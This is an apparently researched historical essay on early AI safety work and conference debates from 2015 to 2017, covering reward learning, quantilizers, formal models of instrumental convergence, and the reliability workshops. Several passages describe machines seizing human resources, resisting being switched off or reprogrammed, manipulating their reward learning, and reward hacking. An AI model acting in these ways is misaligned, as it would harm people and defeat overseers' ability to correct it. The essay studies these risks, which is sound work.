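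Jan Leike, who had worked with Christiano on the comparison method, gave a talk called *Learning Reward Functions*. Ian Goodfellow spoke about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a machine. According to the Future of Life Institute, he argued that a very capable agent might find such inputs for its own reward function just by searching for the highest reward. Uncertainty about human preferences would not protect it, because an adversarial example can make a system arbitrarily confident in a wrong answer. This challenges both Berkeley papers, since a robot asks for help or takes the safe route only when it is unsure.

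Gillian Hadfield compared reward functions to contracts. Nobody can write a contract that covers every contingency, and the parties have reasons to exploit the gaps. She asked what AI designers could learn from the economic theory of incomplete contracts. Krakovna thought AI designers had the harder problem, because people who sign a contract share a good deal of common sense that machines lacked.

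### From video clips to language models

Of these methods, learning from comparisons had the largest practical effect. Christiano and others at OpenAI used it in 2020 to train language models to summarize text, and OpenAI later used it to make them follow instructions. People compared two pieces of text instead of two clips, a reward model learned from their choices, and the language model learned to produce text that the reward model scored highly. This became a standard step in training chatbots.

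Later research has questioned the assumptions behind the comparison formula, which treats every choice as coming from one reward function. If half the people prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, the best fit gives both lengths the same score, and the model learns nothing about what either group wants. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) addresses learning from people whose preferences differ.

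*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats a reward inferred from people's choices as only a proxy, because the true reward is too complex to write down exactly. Its model assumes that, once the true reward is fixed, the proxy does not depend on the environment in which the agent acts. This is more pessimistic than *Inverse Reward Design*, in which the designer chose her proxy to work in a particular environment. The assumption fits Christiano's method poorly while people are still comparing clips, because their answers depend on what the agent is doing at the time. It fits better once the comparisons stop and the agent keeps pursuing the last version of the reward model, as it did in Pong.

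## Limited optimization and instrumental goals in workshop papers

Two papers at the 2016 AAAI workshop in Phoenix consider machines whose objective is still wrong, whereas the value learning papers are about giving a machine a better one. A poster by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares uses a mathematical model to show why such a machine would take resources that people need. In a talk on quantilizers, Jessica Taylor proposed a machine that does not pursue its objective as far as it can. Soares and Taylor worked at MIRI, and Benson-Tilsen, a doctoral student at Berkeley, was an associate there.

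### Why different goals lead to the same behavior

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that capable systems with almost any goal would try to preserve themselves, keep their goals unchanged and gather resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, which holds that agents with very different final goals will share some intermediate goals because those help achieve nearly any final goal. Skeptics replied that cooperation and trade also help achieve nearly any goal, or that the universe has so many resources that a powerful machine would leave humanity alone.

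Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model in which to examine these replies. The universe consists of *n* regions, each in some state *s*ᵢ. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. Its resources determine which actions it can take, and the actions can use up resources or produce new ones. A resource can be energy, matter or a technology. The agent's utility is a sum over regions,

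U(*s*) = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ),

and only the final state counts. The agent chooses the best plan that its resources allow.

The agent is *indifferent* to a region if Uᵢ is the same whatever happens there. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that returns everything it uses plus something extra, as solar panels eventually return the energy used to make them.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to a forest. It can achieve a utility of at most 10 in the other regions without the forest's timber, and 15 with it. If cutting the timber is a "cheap lunch", every optimal plan takes resources from the forest. Another theorem covers an agent that cares about the forest a little. If the state of the forest can change the agent's utility by at most 3, the agent still takes the timber, because it gains 5 in the other regions. If the forest can change its utility by as much as 8, the theorem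 doesn't establish whether the agent takes the timber.

Regions the agent values aren't necessarily safe either. In the paper's "Bit Universe", every region is a row of bits. The agent can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip one. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions weighted more heavily than others. Suppose people live in a region that reads 0101 and like it that way, while the only other region reads 0000 and has a weight of 1.

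- If the human region has a weight of 0, the agent burns all four of its bits and uses the energy to turn the other region into 1111.
- If the weight is 0.1, it does the same, since each bit it burns costs at most 0.1 and gains 1.
- If the weight is 2, it burns bits in the other region and turns the human region into 1111.

The people lose 0101 in every case, because the agent pushes each region to an extreme and their preferences lie elsewhere.

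In this model, an agent that can collect energy from both Earth and space will do so, even though space contains far more, unless stripping Earth uses more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought that unlikely, since an average square meter of land holds about 100 million joules in living matter and receives about 10 million more from the sun each day. They accepted that the agent would trade with people, but only while it gained more from trade than from force.

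### What the model assumes

Much depends on whether a machine would gain more resources by taking them from people than it would use up in overcoming their resistance. Benson-Tilsen and Soares granted that cooperation may be the easiest way to get resources unless the machine is much more powerful than humanity. They did not model whether such a machine will exist.

They also listed technical limits. No real system can find the best of all possible plans, so the theorems describe what a very capable system would do if it could work out how. The agent is outside its universe, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent. The regions have sharp boundaries, unlike anything in physics. The model also counts only the final state, so an agent that objects to theft regardless of the result does not fit it.

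The paper concludes that "most agents" would have a strong incentive to gather resources, but each theorem applies to one utility function at a time, and none establishes how many utility functions meet its conditions. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues addressed that gap with theorems about most reward functions in certain environments. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad considers both papers and asks how much such results bear on whether AI will soon pose an existential threat.

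The blog post *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'* is more favorable. Its author was surprised that anyone had proved the thesis even in a toy model, and became slightly more worried about existential risk. Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote that their theorems were not difficult and would seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The proof should therefore be more persuasive to people who doubted that the conclusion follows from the assumptions than to people who doubt the assumptions.

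The paper concludes that designers should either give a powerful agent a goal that captures what people care about or avoid building an agent that maximizes. Quantilizers are an attempt at the second.

### How a quantilizer works

The abstract of Taylor's paper gives the example of a machine tasked with making money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Its designers left crashes out of its utility function, so a maximizer will cause one if that makes the most money.

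A *q-quantilizer* needs a *base distribution*, which assigns a probability *p*(*a*) to each action *a*, such as the probability that a human would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction *q* of the total probability, and draws one of them at random in proportion to *p*(*a*). With *q* = 1 it samples from the base distribution, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer.

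Suppose a human trader would be equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans. The most profitable one crashes the market, causing 10 units of harm that the utility function omits, and the others do no harm. The trader causes a crash once in 1,000 times, for an expected harm of 0.01 units. A maximizer always causes a crash, for 10 units of harm. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the 100 most profitable plans, so it causes a crash once in 100 times, for an expected harm of 0.1 units.

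This is the worst it can do relative to the trader. Concentrating all its choices on a tenth of the base distribution makes each of those actions ten times as likely as before and rules out the rest. In general, if Q(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a*, then Q(*a*) is at most *p*(*a*)/*q*. For any hidden cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative,

Σ Q(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ Σ [*p*(*a*)/*q*] *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) Σ *p*(*a*) *c*(*a*).

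The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, so here it is at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The designers do not need to know which plan is dangerous or what kind of harm they forgot.

Taylor also proved that no other method does better under the same restriction. If nobody knows where the hidden harm lies, the only protection is to cap how much more likely any action can become. Under a cap of ten times the base probability, an agent gets the most utility by raising the best tenth of the actions to the cap and dropping the others, which is what a 0.1-quantilizer does. In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Ryan Carey explained why a penalty for unusual actions is not a substitute. An agent that subtracts such a penalty and then takes the highest-scoring action still settles on a single action, which may carry all of the hidden harm.

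Quantilizers also improve on *satisficing* agents, which Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s and which accept any plan above some threshold. A satisficer might build a powerful maximizer to do its work, since that would easily pass the threshold. A quantilizer is unlikely to do so if the base distribution makes such a step very rare.

### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If 5% of human traders commit fraud and fraud is highly profitable, those plans can make up half of the top tenth. A 0.1-quantilizer then commits fraud half the time without exceeding its limit. Designers could choose a more cautious distribution, but the cap also applies to good actions. If a human has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a cure for a disease, a 0.1-quantilizer based on that human has at most a one-in-100,000 chance.

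A uniform distribution over everything the agent could do is simple to write down, but it makes bizarre actions as likely as ordinary ones. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform base among the decision rules it studies. Limited optimization is therefore not enough to avoid instrumental goals if the base distribution doesn't favor ordinary behavior.

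Repeated decisions cause another problem when harm comes only from a combination of steps. If the costs of separate decisions simply add up, a thousand decisions in the trading example cost at most 100, compared with 10 for the trader. But suppose a harmful scheme needs ten unusual steps in a row, each of which a human would take one time in ten. A human would complete it about once in ten billion attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer that decides step by step would complete it every time if each step ranks in the top tenth when its turn comes. Choosing among whole plans at the start would keep the factor at ten, but it requires a base distribution over complete plans.

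The proof also assumes that hidden effects can only be bad. Suppose half of the ordinary plans have a hidden gain of 100 and the other half a hidden loss of 100. The average is 0, so the base distribution looks harmless, yet the top tenth may consist entirely of plans from the bad half. Carey wrote that only straightforward imitation keeps a guarantee in that case. If hidden losses have a known limit and hidden gains do not, either imitating or maximizing gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. Quantilizing suits tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough and people rarely cause the damage to be avoided. Carey considered it an open question whether any important tasks are like this. A commenter in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, called training a quantilizer an open problem.

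### Refereed papers at UAI and TARK

Some of the same people published mathematical work in refereed proceedings at conferences other than the main four.

Jan Leike, Taylor and Benya Fallenstein presented "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" at UAI in 2016. An agent that uses Bayes' rule to predict another agent can learn the other's strategy only if it gave that strategy some probability at the start. This is hard to arrange when the other agent is equally complex and is also predicting the first. The paper constructs a set of strategies large enough to include those of the agents themselves, and shows that agents of a certain kind learn to play close to an equilibrium, in which none could gain much by changing only its own strategy. The construction relies on an idealized device called a reflective oracle, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares had suggested for putting the agent inside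 their model universe.

The other paper was a short version of "Logical Induction", which Scott Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Taylor presented in 2017 at TARK, a conference on theories of rationality and knowledge. They described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The probabilities work like market prices, and no trader using a fast program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. For example, if no fast program can find a pattern in the digits of π, the algorithm learns to give each possible value of a very distant digit a probability of about one in ten.

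### What reached machine learning conferences by 2017

*AAAI Workshop* (2016), from the computer science bibliography dblp, lists both Phoenix papers in the workshop's technical report. Quantilization appeared the next year at a larger refereed conference, IJCAI-17, as one part of the paper on corrupted rewards by Everitt and colleagues.

NIPS and ICML do not appear to have published a main-track paper by 2017 on quantilizers, the model of instrumental goals, reflective oracles or logical induction. The grain-of-truth paper appeared at UAI, which publishes a good deal of machine learning, so it counts as a machine learning conference paper under a broader definition.

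Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote that their paper had practical relevance only as preparation for later problems. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, MIRI's 2016 agenda for machine learning, included "mild optimization" and the removal of instrumental incentives among eight open topics. In it, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues sought guarantees that might seem extreme for the systems of the day, and said they spent less effort building on existing research than Dario Amodei and colleagues did in a rival agenda. Carey wrote in 2019 that the usefulness of quantilization had mostly yet to be tested in experiments. His paper on the subject appeared that year at another workshop, Safe Machine Learning at ICLR, according to the University of Cambridge's *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019).

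These features may have kept the work out of NIPS and ICML, but this is an inference. Neither conference published a list of rejected papers, and the researchers may never have submitted the work there. UAI and TARK also suited papers on probability and rational belief. A lack of experiments can't be the whole reason, because both NIPS and ICML accept theoretical papers, and the NIPS paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning had only a small simulation. That paper, however, used a standard model of sequential decisions and connected its results to algorithms that researchers already ran. Turner and colleagues later took a similar approach, restating instrumental convergence for Markov decision processes, the usual model in reinforcement learning, and NeurIPS published the result in 2021. By then the field was also more receptive to long-term safety, so the change of model may not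 fully explain the paper's acceptance.

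## The NIPS 2015 symposium on the societal impacts of machine learning

NIPS gave the debate over long-term AI a large audience before the conference published much research on the subject. The symposium "Algorithms Among Us: the Societal Impacts of Machine Learning" ran from 3 p.m. to 9 p.m. on December 10, 2015, in Montréal. NeurIPS's *Algorithms Among Us* lists three organizers: Michael Osborne of Oxford, who studied how computers affect employment; Adrian Weller of Cambridge, who had worked in trading and investment before he turned to machine learning; and Murray Shanahan, a professor of robotics at Imperial College London who had written a book on the technological singularity. NIPS chose their proposal as one of its three symposia that year, along with one on deep learning and one on brains, minds and machines.

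### Purpose and program

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Sheffield and one of the panelists, traces the event to the 2014 NIPS banquet. In *Machine Learning Futures 1* (2016) he recalls that Elon Musk had compared developing AI to summoning a demon. Researchers who were still struggling to make machines recognize speech and objects found this ridiculous. But the people at Lawrence's table agreed that if they stayed out of the public debate, someone else would speak for them.

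In their statement of purpose, on the *Algorithms Among Us* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the organizers asked researchers to consider the consequences of their work, particularly for privacy, military robotics, employment and liability. They warned that a field that ignores public debate may become its victim, as genetic engineering had.

| Time | Session | Speakers |
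|---|---|---|
| 3:00 | Overview, then talks on economics and law | Tom Dietterich, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ian Kerr |
| 3:50 | Panel: "Near-term issues" | Dietterich, Kerr, Brynjolfsson, Finale Doshi-Velez, Neil Lawrence, Cynthia Dwork; Osborne moderating |
| 5:00 | Panel: "Human-level AI – if, how, and when?" | Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Gary Marcus, Shane Legg, Dietterich; Shanahan moderating |
| 7:00 | Talks | Nick Bostrom, Percy Liang |
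| 7:40 | Panel: "What if we succeed? Research priorities for beneficial AI" | LeCun, Ng, Bostrom, Dwork, Liang, Richard Mallah, Legg, Dietterich; Weller moderating |

Excluding breaks, the near-term session lasted 90 minutes and the two sessions on human-level AI lasted 180 minutes in total, although the four subjects in the statement of purpose were mostly near-term.

Besides the videos, there are two main written reports, Conn's *The AI Wars* (2015) and Krakovna's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015). Both writers had helped with the event on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which co-sponsored it. An attendee's diary, *NIPS 2015 by the day* (2015), is more independent but often leaves out who said what. The diarist was glad to see a large crowd but suspected that self-preservation was part of the reason for the turnout.

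### Jobs

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the world was entering a second machine age. The machines of the industrial revolution had replaced muscle power, and computers were now supplying mental power. He said computers might replace people instead of making their work more productive. He added that technology had always destroyed and created jobs, but that skills and institutions were no longer keeping up with it.

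According to Conn, almost every speaker agreed that AI could harm the job market. LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, was less worried, because the world had recovered from the job losses caused by the steam engine. Brynjolfsson and Ng replied that technology was now changing much faster. Their reply is reasonable if the problem is retraining, since a worker who needs four years to learn a new trade can adapt to one upheaval in a generation but not to one every five years, but it does not show that fewer jobs will exist in the end.

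The speakers discussed a basic income and paying people to go back to school, but some worried about the psychological toll of unemployment. Bostrom was more cheerful, pointing out that aristocrats, children and retired people have always lived without jobs and found ways to enjoy their time. However, all three groups have support, such as an estate, a parent or a pension. His examples show that people can live well without work if they have an income, which leaves the political question of who would provide it.

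### Legal responsibility

Ian Kerr, who held a research chair in ethics, law and technology at the University of Ottawa, said that computers could already make contracts, but that liability was harder. A manufacturer usually has to pay when a defect in its product hurts someone. But if a self-driving car steers into a wall to save a small child and injures its passenger, the car has no defect, because it did what its makers programmed it to do. Kerr mentioned the legal principle *volenti non fit injuria*, under which people who knowingly take a risk accept the consequences. This arguably applies to a passenger in a self-driving car, but not to a pedestrian, who never agreed to the risk.

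He also asked whom to trust when a diagnostic program disagrees with a doctor, and who is to blame if the doctor overrules the program and is wrong. A good track record does not settle the matter. Suppose that on a yes-or-no diagnosis the program is right 95% of the time and the doctor 90%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree in 14% of cases, and the program will be right in about two thirds of those. A hospital that always follows the program will do better on average. But in nearly a third of the disputed cases, the hospital will have rejected its doctor's correct diagnosis, and an injured patient could use that in court.

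The panel that followed returned to the trolley problem, which had dominated the talks on ethical dilemmas in Austin that January. One speaker said that a real car has uncertain information and a fraction of a second to act, so it may not be able to consult its driver. Another, probably Lawrence, said that some ethical questions have no right answer because nobody knows the objective, and that trying to build a single system of values into a machine may be futile. Someone replied that researchers already have robust loss functions, which let a system perform acceptably even if its objective is somewhat wrong. These help when a designer has written down the right objective badly, but not when people disagree about what the objective should be.

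### Ng's argument from forecasting

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, was the most outspoken skeptic about human-level AI. He had already compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and in Montréal he moved the comparison to the star system Alpha Centauri. As Krakovna reports his main argument, even superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, cannot predict anything five years ahead, so longer forecasts are useless. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs:

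1. Nobody can make useful predictions more than about five years ahead.
2. Human-level AI will not arrive within five years.
3. So nobody can make useful predictions about human-level AI.
4. A danger is worth worrying about now only if someone can make useful predictions about it.
5. So human-level AI is not worth worrying about now.

Shanahan replied that if everything beyond five years is uncertain, nobody can rule out human-level AI in 20 years. He accepted Ng's first premise and used it against the comparison with Alpha Centauri. Astronomers know how far away Alpha Centauri is, and engineers know how fast rockets fly, so they have good reason to think that nobody will settle there soon. A researcher who cannot predict more than five years ahead has no such reason to call human-level AI remote. Ng and LeCun also raised the possibility of another "AI winter", a long period with little progress,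 but that is also a forecast, so Ng's first premise counts against it.

The fourth premise is also doubtful. People buy fire insurance without being able to predict a fire, because they need only a rough idea of how likely it is and how much damage it would do. Shanahan does not provide even a rough idea in his reply. If the chance of human-level AI is 2% in each year from the sixth to the twentieth, the total chance is about 26%. If it is 0.1% a year, the total is about 1.5%. Nobody could rule out human-level AI in either case, but the first figure would justify much more research than the second.

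A stronger argument for Ng's conclusion is that, even if human-level AI arrives in 20 years, research done in 2015 may have been about the wrong kind of machine. A housing plan for Mars would likewise be guesswork before anyone knew how settlers would live there. To answer this argument, supporters of early research have to name problems that people can usefully study in advance.

Ng did approve of other people's work, but the accounts disagree about which work he meant. Conn quotes him as glad that "other parts of society" were studying the ethics of AI. Krakovna writes that he endorsed research on long-term safety, saying it was not his cup of tea but someone should do it. In the diary, he does not mind if other people work on general AI. Conn's is the only direct quotation, but it is less specific than Krakovna's account. If Krakovna is right, Ng cannot have held the fourth premise strictly,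 since useless forecasts would make safety research a waste of anyone's time. His position makes more sense as the view that the danger deserves a few specialists but not the attention of the whole field.

### Fog, mountains and human instincts

LeCun compared the steps remaining before general AI to mountains in fog, some visible and an unknown number hidden. One visible mountain was unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabeled data. The comparison is a good argument against confident predictions that general AI will arrive soon, because anyone who counts only the visible problems will probably underestimate how much work remains. But there could be few or many hidden problems, so the comparison does not show that general AI is as remote as Alpha Centauri.

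LeCun also warned against imagining that an advanced machine would resemble a person. He said human intelligence is much less general than people like to think. Evolution gave us instincts for survival, our brains can process only certain kinds of signal efficiently, and we are slow at adding numbers. We find other kinds of intelligence hard to imagine because our own is the only example we have. He said machines would not have the drives that make people "do bad things to each other", and he could think of no reason to build in an instinct for self-preservation.

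This is a good answer to films in which robots come to hate their makers, but it does not answer Bostrom's 2012 paper or the corrigibility paper, because neither relies on human drives to explain why a machine might resist being switched off. LeCun could have replied that the papers' argument assumes a machine that plans far ahead in pursuit of a fixed goal, and that nobody has to build such a machine. Neither Conn nor Krakovna records an exchange on this point.

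The panelists agreed that human-level AI would not arrive in a single event. One expected engineers to add capabilities gradually and produce systems with strengths and weaknesses different from ours. Another suggested that people might later see a turning point in when computers became able to read general texts on any subject. Gradual progress would give researchers a chance to learn from the failures of weaker systems, which favors dealing with problems as they arise, but only if stronger systems fail in the same ways.

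### What to study in advance

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized". Krakovna took him to mean that the dangers were not as imminent as the media suggested, but that the research problems deserved more thought and money. On the last panel he named four:

- **Goal stability.** A system that learns or modifies itself should keep the goal its designers gave it.
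- **Interruptibility.** This became the subject of Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper.
- **Containment.** Researchers should be able to run a system in a "sandbox", a closed environment that limits its effects on the outside world.
- **Formal versions of thought experiments.** Researchers should turn informal arguments, such as those in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, into mathematics that they can check.

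The list partly addresses the worry about studying the wrong machine. Orseau and Armstrong's results apply to ordinary learning algorithms, and two months after the symposium Benson-Tilsen and Soares presented a formal version of one of Bostrom's arguments. But the corrigibility paper had shown that goal stability can conflict with correction, so the designer has to decide which changes a machine should allow to its goal.

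Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, gave a talk called "On the Elusiveness of a Specification for AI". A *specification* is an exact statement of what a program has to do. Sorting a list is easy to specify because the output only has to contain the same items as the input, in sorted order. Nobody can write an equally exact definition of a good translation or a safe drive to work. Machine learning therefore usually replaces the specification with examples and a target for average accuracy, which gives no assurance about cases unlike the examples.

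Slides from a later talk by Liang (2017) contain two attempts at a better specification. One requires a program to give a correct answer or say "don't know". Liang's program turns questions such as "What is the population of Texas?" into database queries. In principle, it considers every way of translating words into parts of a query that fits all its training examples, and answers only if they all give the same result.

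If the words "population" and "of" always appear together in training, the program cannot determine which of them carries the meaning. It can still answer a question about "the population of Utah", because both interpretations produce the same query. It answers "don't know" to "the area of Utah", because "of" might be the word that means population. Checking every possible translation would be slow, so the program compares two chosen at random. The method assumes that some translation makes no errors. If so, that translation is among those that fit the training data, and any answer they all share is correct. A single mislabeled training example could make that assumption false. The other specification requires a system to estimate its own accuracy on new, unlabeled examples.

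Both attempts concern narrow tasks, and neither would produce a specification for a machine that acts in the world. But they show how to make some progress without a complete specification, by building a system that detects when its examples don't settle a question. *Inverse Reward Design* later took a similar approach to reward functions.

Bostrom opened the evening session. Either in his talk or in the discussion, he said that thinking machines would be more like the rise of the human species than like the steam engine, and that a superintelligent AI would be the last invention people ever had to make. The comparison with a new species is much more ambitious than Brynjolfsson's second machine age, which changes what people do for a living, because a new dominant species might leave people with no say in what happens. In *Review of Superintelligence* (2016), Lawrence complained that the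 public took Bostrom's book to be about machine learning and treated it as gospel, although Bostrom was a philosopher.

### Near-term and long-term questions in one program

The organizers put both kinds of question to some of the same people. Dietterich sat on all three panels, and Dwork, a Microsoft researcher, sat on the first and the last. Some problems also came up in both halves. The near-term panel's dispute about unknown objectives is an everyday version of Liang's subject, and the speakers disagreed about interpretability in both current and future systems.

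Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, said that people needed to prepare for better AI, not only for human-level AI, because security problems had already appeared. Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist at Harvard, pointed out that if people dislike what a machine does, they can reprogram it. That was true of the systems of 2015, but the corrigibility paper predicted that a more capable machine would resist being reprogrammed.

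The combination left little room for privacy and military robotics. They were half of the subjects in the statement of purpose, but neither had a talk of its own, and the program listed the military only as something the near-term panel would "perhaps" discuss. None of the three written accounts mentions a debate about either subject. Lawrence noticed a similar gap in January 2016 at "The Future of AI", a three-day meeting at New York University that LeCun had proposed. It brought together economists, philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers, and ended with a session on AI safety. In *AI and ML Futures 4* (2016), Lawrence called such meetings vital but complained that the speakers hardly ever mentioned data, on which all the recent progress depended.

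### Law and public opinion at NIPS 2016

The next year Weller organized a narrower symposium, Machine Learning and the Law, with Thomas Grant, Conrad McDonnell and Jatinder Singh. It met in Barcelona on December 8, 2016. NeurIPS's *Machine Learning and the Law* lists privacy, liability, transparency and fairness as its themes, with examples such as bank loans and predictions of whether a prisoner will offend again. The organizers wanted to tell researchers about new legislation, especially the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and to help lawyers and engineers shape better policy. *NIPS ML in the Law symposium 2016 notes*, by an attendee, gcr (2017), records an argument on the panel that people cannot contest a decision they have no way to test, so a company that cannot explain an important decision should not automate it. Someone else worried that, without a standard for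 correct explanations, different groups would explain the same algorithm in conflicting ways. The other two symposia that year were about deep learning and recurrent neural networks, so none of the three continued the debate on human-level AI.

The day after the law symposium, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held a lunchtime session on public views of machine learning. NIPS listed it as a workshop, although one attendee's notes call it a symposium. The Royal Society had commissioned a survey of just under 1,000 people in the UK. According to Robohub's *Machine learning requires careful stewardship says Royal Society*, only 9% had heard the term "machine learning", though the vast majority knew of at least one use of it. NeurIPS's *People and machines* notes that much of what the public heard about machine learning concerned accidents with autonomous machines or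 job losses. The speakers encouraged researchers to explain their work to the public themselves, as the group at the 2014 banquet had wanted.

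## The Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild workshops, 2016–2017

The workshop series Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild began six months after the 2015 NIPS symposium, where researchers debated long-term AI in front of a large audience. The workshop organizers instead asked researchers for technical papers. The series met at ICML in New York on June 23, 2016, at NIPS in Barcelona on December 9, 2016, and at ICML in Sydney on August 11, 2017. Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Adrian Weller, one of the symposium's organizers, helped run all three workshops. In their announcements, the workshop organizers asked when people can trust a system that has worked well in the past to keep working in new conditions.

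### Distributional shift and four kinds of reliability

Suppose a program that recognizes objects in photographs errs on 1% of ordinary photographs and on 30% of rare ones, such as those taken in fog. If 5% of its inputs are foggy, its overall error is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%.

If winter comes and half of its inputs are foggy, the error is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 30% = 15.5%.

The program has not changed and is as accurate as before on each kind of photograph, but it now makes more than six times as many mistakes overall. The cause is *distributional shift*, a difference between a system's training data and the data it is used on.

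The announcement for the NIPS meeting, NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, divides reliability into four aspects:

- *Robustness* is good performance in spite of new conditions, corrupted data, a wrong model or an adversary. A more robust program would err on fewer than 30% of the foggy photographs.
- *Awareness* is a system's ability to detect that conditions have changed or that its predictions are no longer reliable. An aware program would recognize fog and pass those photographs to a person.
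- *Adaptation* is adjustment to new situations or objectives, for example by retraining on foggy photographs.
- *Monitoring* covers the tools that let people follow how well the system is doing. Someone who checked a sample of its answers every week would notice the rise in errors.

Detecting a problem does not help much if nobody has time to act on it. If the program passes every foggy photograph to a person, its error rate on the rest stays at 1%, but the person has to review 50 of every 100 photographs instead of 5. The organizers were particularly interested in systems that operate at a scale that makes human monitoring difficult or impossible.

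### What the calls for papers asked for

In the call for papers for the first workshop, Steinhardt (2016) asked for work on robustness, adaptation and monitoring. He named autonomous driving and automated surgical assistants as uses where reliability was critical, and also said that AI systems should be "robust and beneficial in the long run". The wording resembles the title of a 2015 open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI. Two of the six organizers, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, worked at MIRI.

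By September, Critch, Taylor and Tom Dietterich had left the team, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and David Duvenaud had joined. The NIPS call, Steinhardt (2016), also titled *CfP*, replaces the earlier mention of the long run with a call for assurances of reliability as systems grow in autonomy and complexity. It also adds two aspects, awareness and value learning. The questions under value learning are how a system could learn a value function that balances all relevant considerations, how it should act while uncertain about that function, and whether it would reflect the values of the people who use it.

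Hadfield-Menell was working on these questions in his papers on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the off switch, so his arrival may explain the addition. However, the first call already included the question of how an agent should act in radically new contexts when it is uncertain about its loss function, the number it is trying to minimize. The official abstract for the NIPS meeting omits value learning, but the program included it.

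The 2017 call for papers (Weller, 2017) repeats the three questions about value learning word for word but calls the topic "value alignment". It adds reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designer did not intend, and links to OpenAI's account of a boat-racing program that circled in a lagoon. It also covers what happens to a system's guarantees if the people around it make poor choices or are hostile.

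| | ICML, June 2016 | NIPS, December 2016 | ICML, August 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizers | Steinhardt, Dietterich, Liang, Critch, Taylor, Weller | Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell, Weller, Duvenaud, Liang | Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Weller, Milli |
| Main aspects in the call | Robustness, adaptation, monitoring | Robustness, awareness, adaptation, value learning, monitoring | Robustness, awareness, adaptation |
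| Other questions | Uncertainty about the loss function | – | Monitoring, value alignment, reward hacking, human factors |
| Examples of use | Autonomous driving, surgical assistants | Self-driving cars, surgical assistants | Self-driving cars, surgical assistants |

The explicit reference to the long run therefore disappeared, while a larger share of the questions came from long-term safety research. None of the calls mentions superintelligence or human-level AI. The question of how to act when uncertain about one's values, for example, applies to a surgical assistant as well as to a much more capable machine, so researchers could submit a paper without taking a position on the distant future. A paper's acceptance therefore doesn't show whether its authors cared about long-term safety.

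Papers were held to workshop standards. In 2017 authors could submit up to four pages, reviewers could see their names, and the second deadline was less than four weeks before the meeting.

### The NIPS program

The fullest surviving program, from Barcelona, lists seven half-hour talks, five shorter ones, three rounds of brief poster presentations and a closing panel, "What are the challenges to making machine learning reliable in practice?" (NIPS, 2016).

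Much of the day was about systems already in use. Martin Zinkevich gave rules for reliable machine learning, and D. Sculley presented a rubric for scoring how well a team tests a system before putting it into production. Mykel Kochenderfer described building and checking the AI behind a new aircraft collision avoidance system. Suciu's talk, "Summoning Demons", was about bugs in machine learning software that an attacker could exploit.

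Yishay Mansour spoke about *robust inference*, which treats prediction as a game against an adversary. The adversary corrupts the input in one of a fixed list of ways, and the predictor must infer the truth from the corrupted input. For example, if three otherwise accurate sensors report whether a road is clear and the adversary can falsify any one report, a majority vote is always right. With only two sensors, a disagreement shows that one report is false, but not which. Mansour described efficient, near-optimal strategies, including for an adversary who sees the true input before choosing how to corrupt it. The guarantee covers only the listed kinds of corruption, so it does not extend to unforeseen attacks.

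Going by the titles, Anca Dragan's "Learning Reliable Objectives" was the only one of the twelve talks about a system's objective. Papers on objectives included one by Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike on agents that might manipulate the process by which they learn their reward, and a poster on the drawbacks of making robots too compliant about being switched off. Krakovna wrote that the law symposium and the interpretability workshop that year focused on near-term issues, while this workshop "also covered long-term problems".

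CSER, one of the sponsors, hoped that regular workshops would embed safety in the wider field and give researchers somewhere to publish. It counts 29 papers "in AI safety" at the meeting, but that figure evidently covers all kinds of reliability, so it cannot measure interest in long-term safety. No comparable count is available for the two ICML meetings. ICML (2017) lists only the organizers and an abstract for the Sydney workshop, although it gives full schedules for several others.

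### Estimating errors without labels

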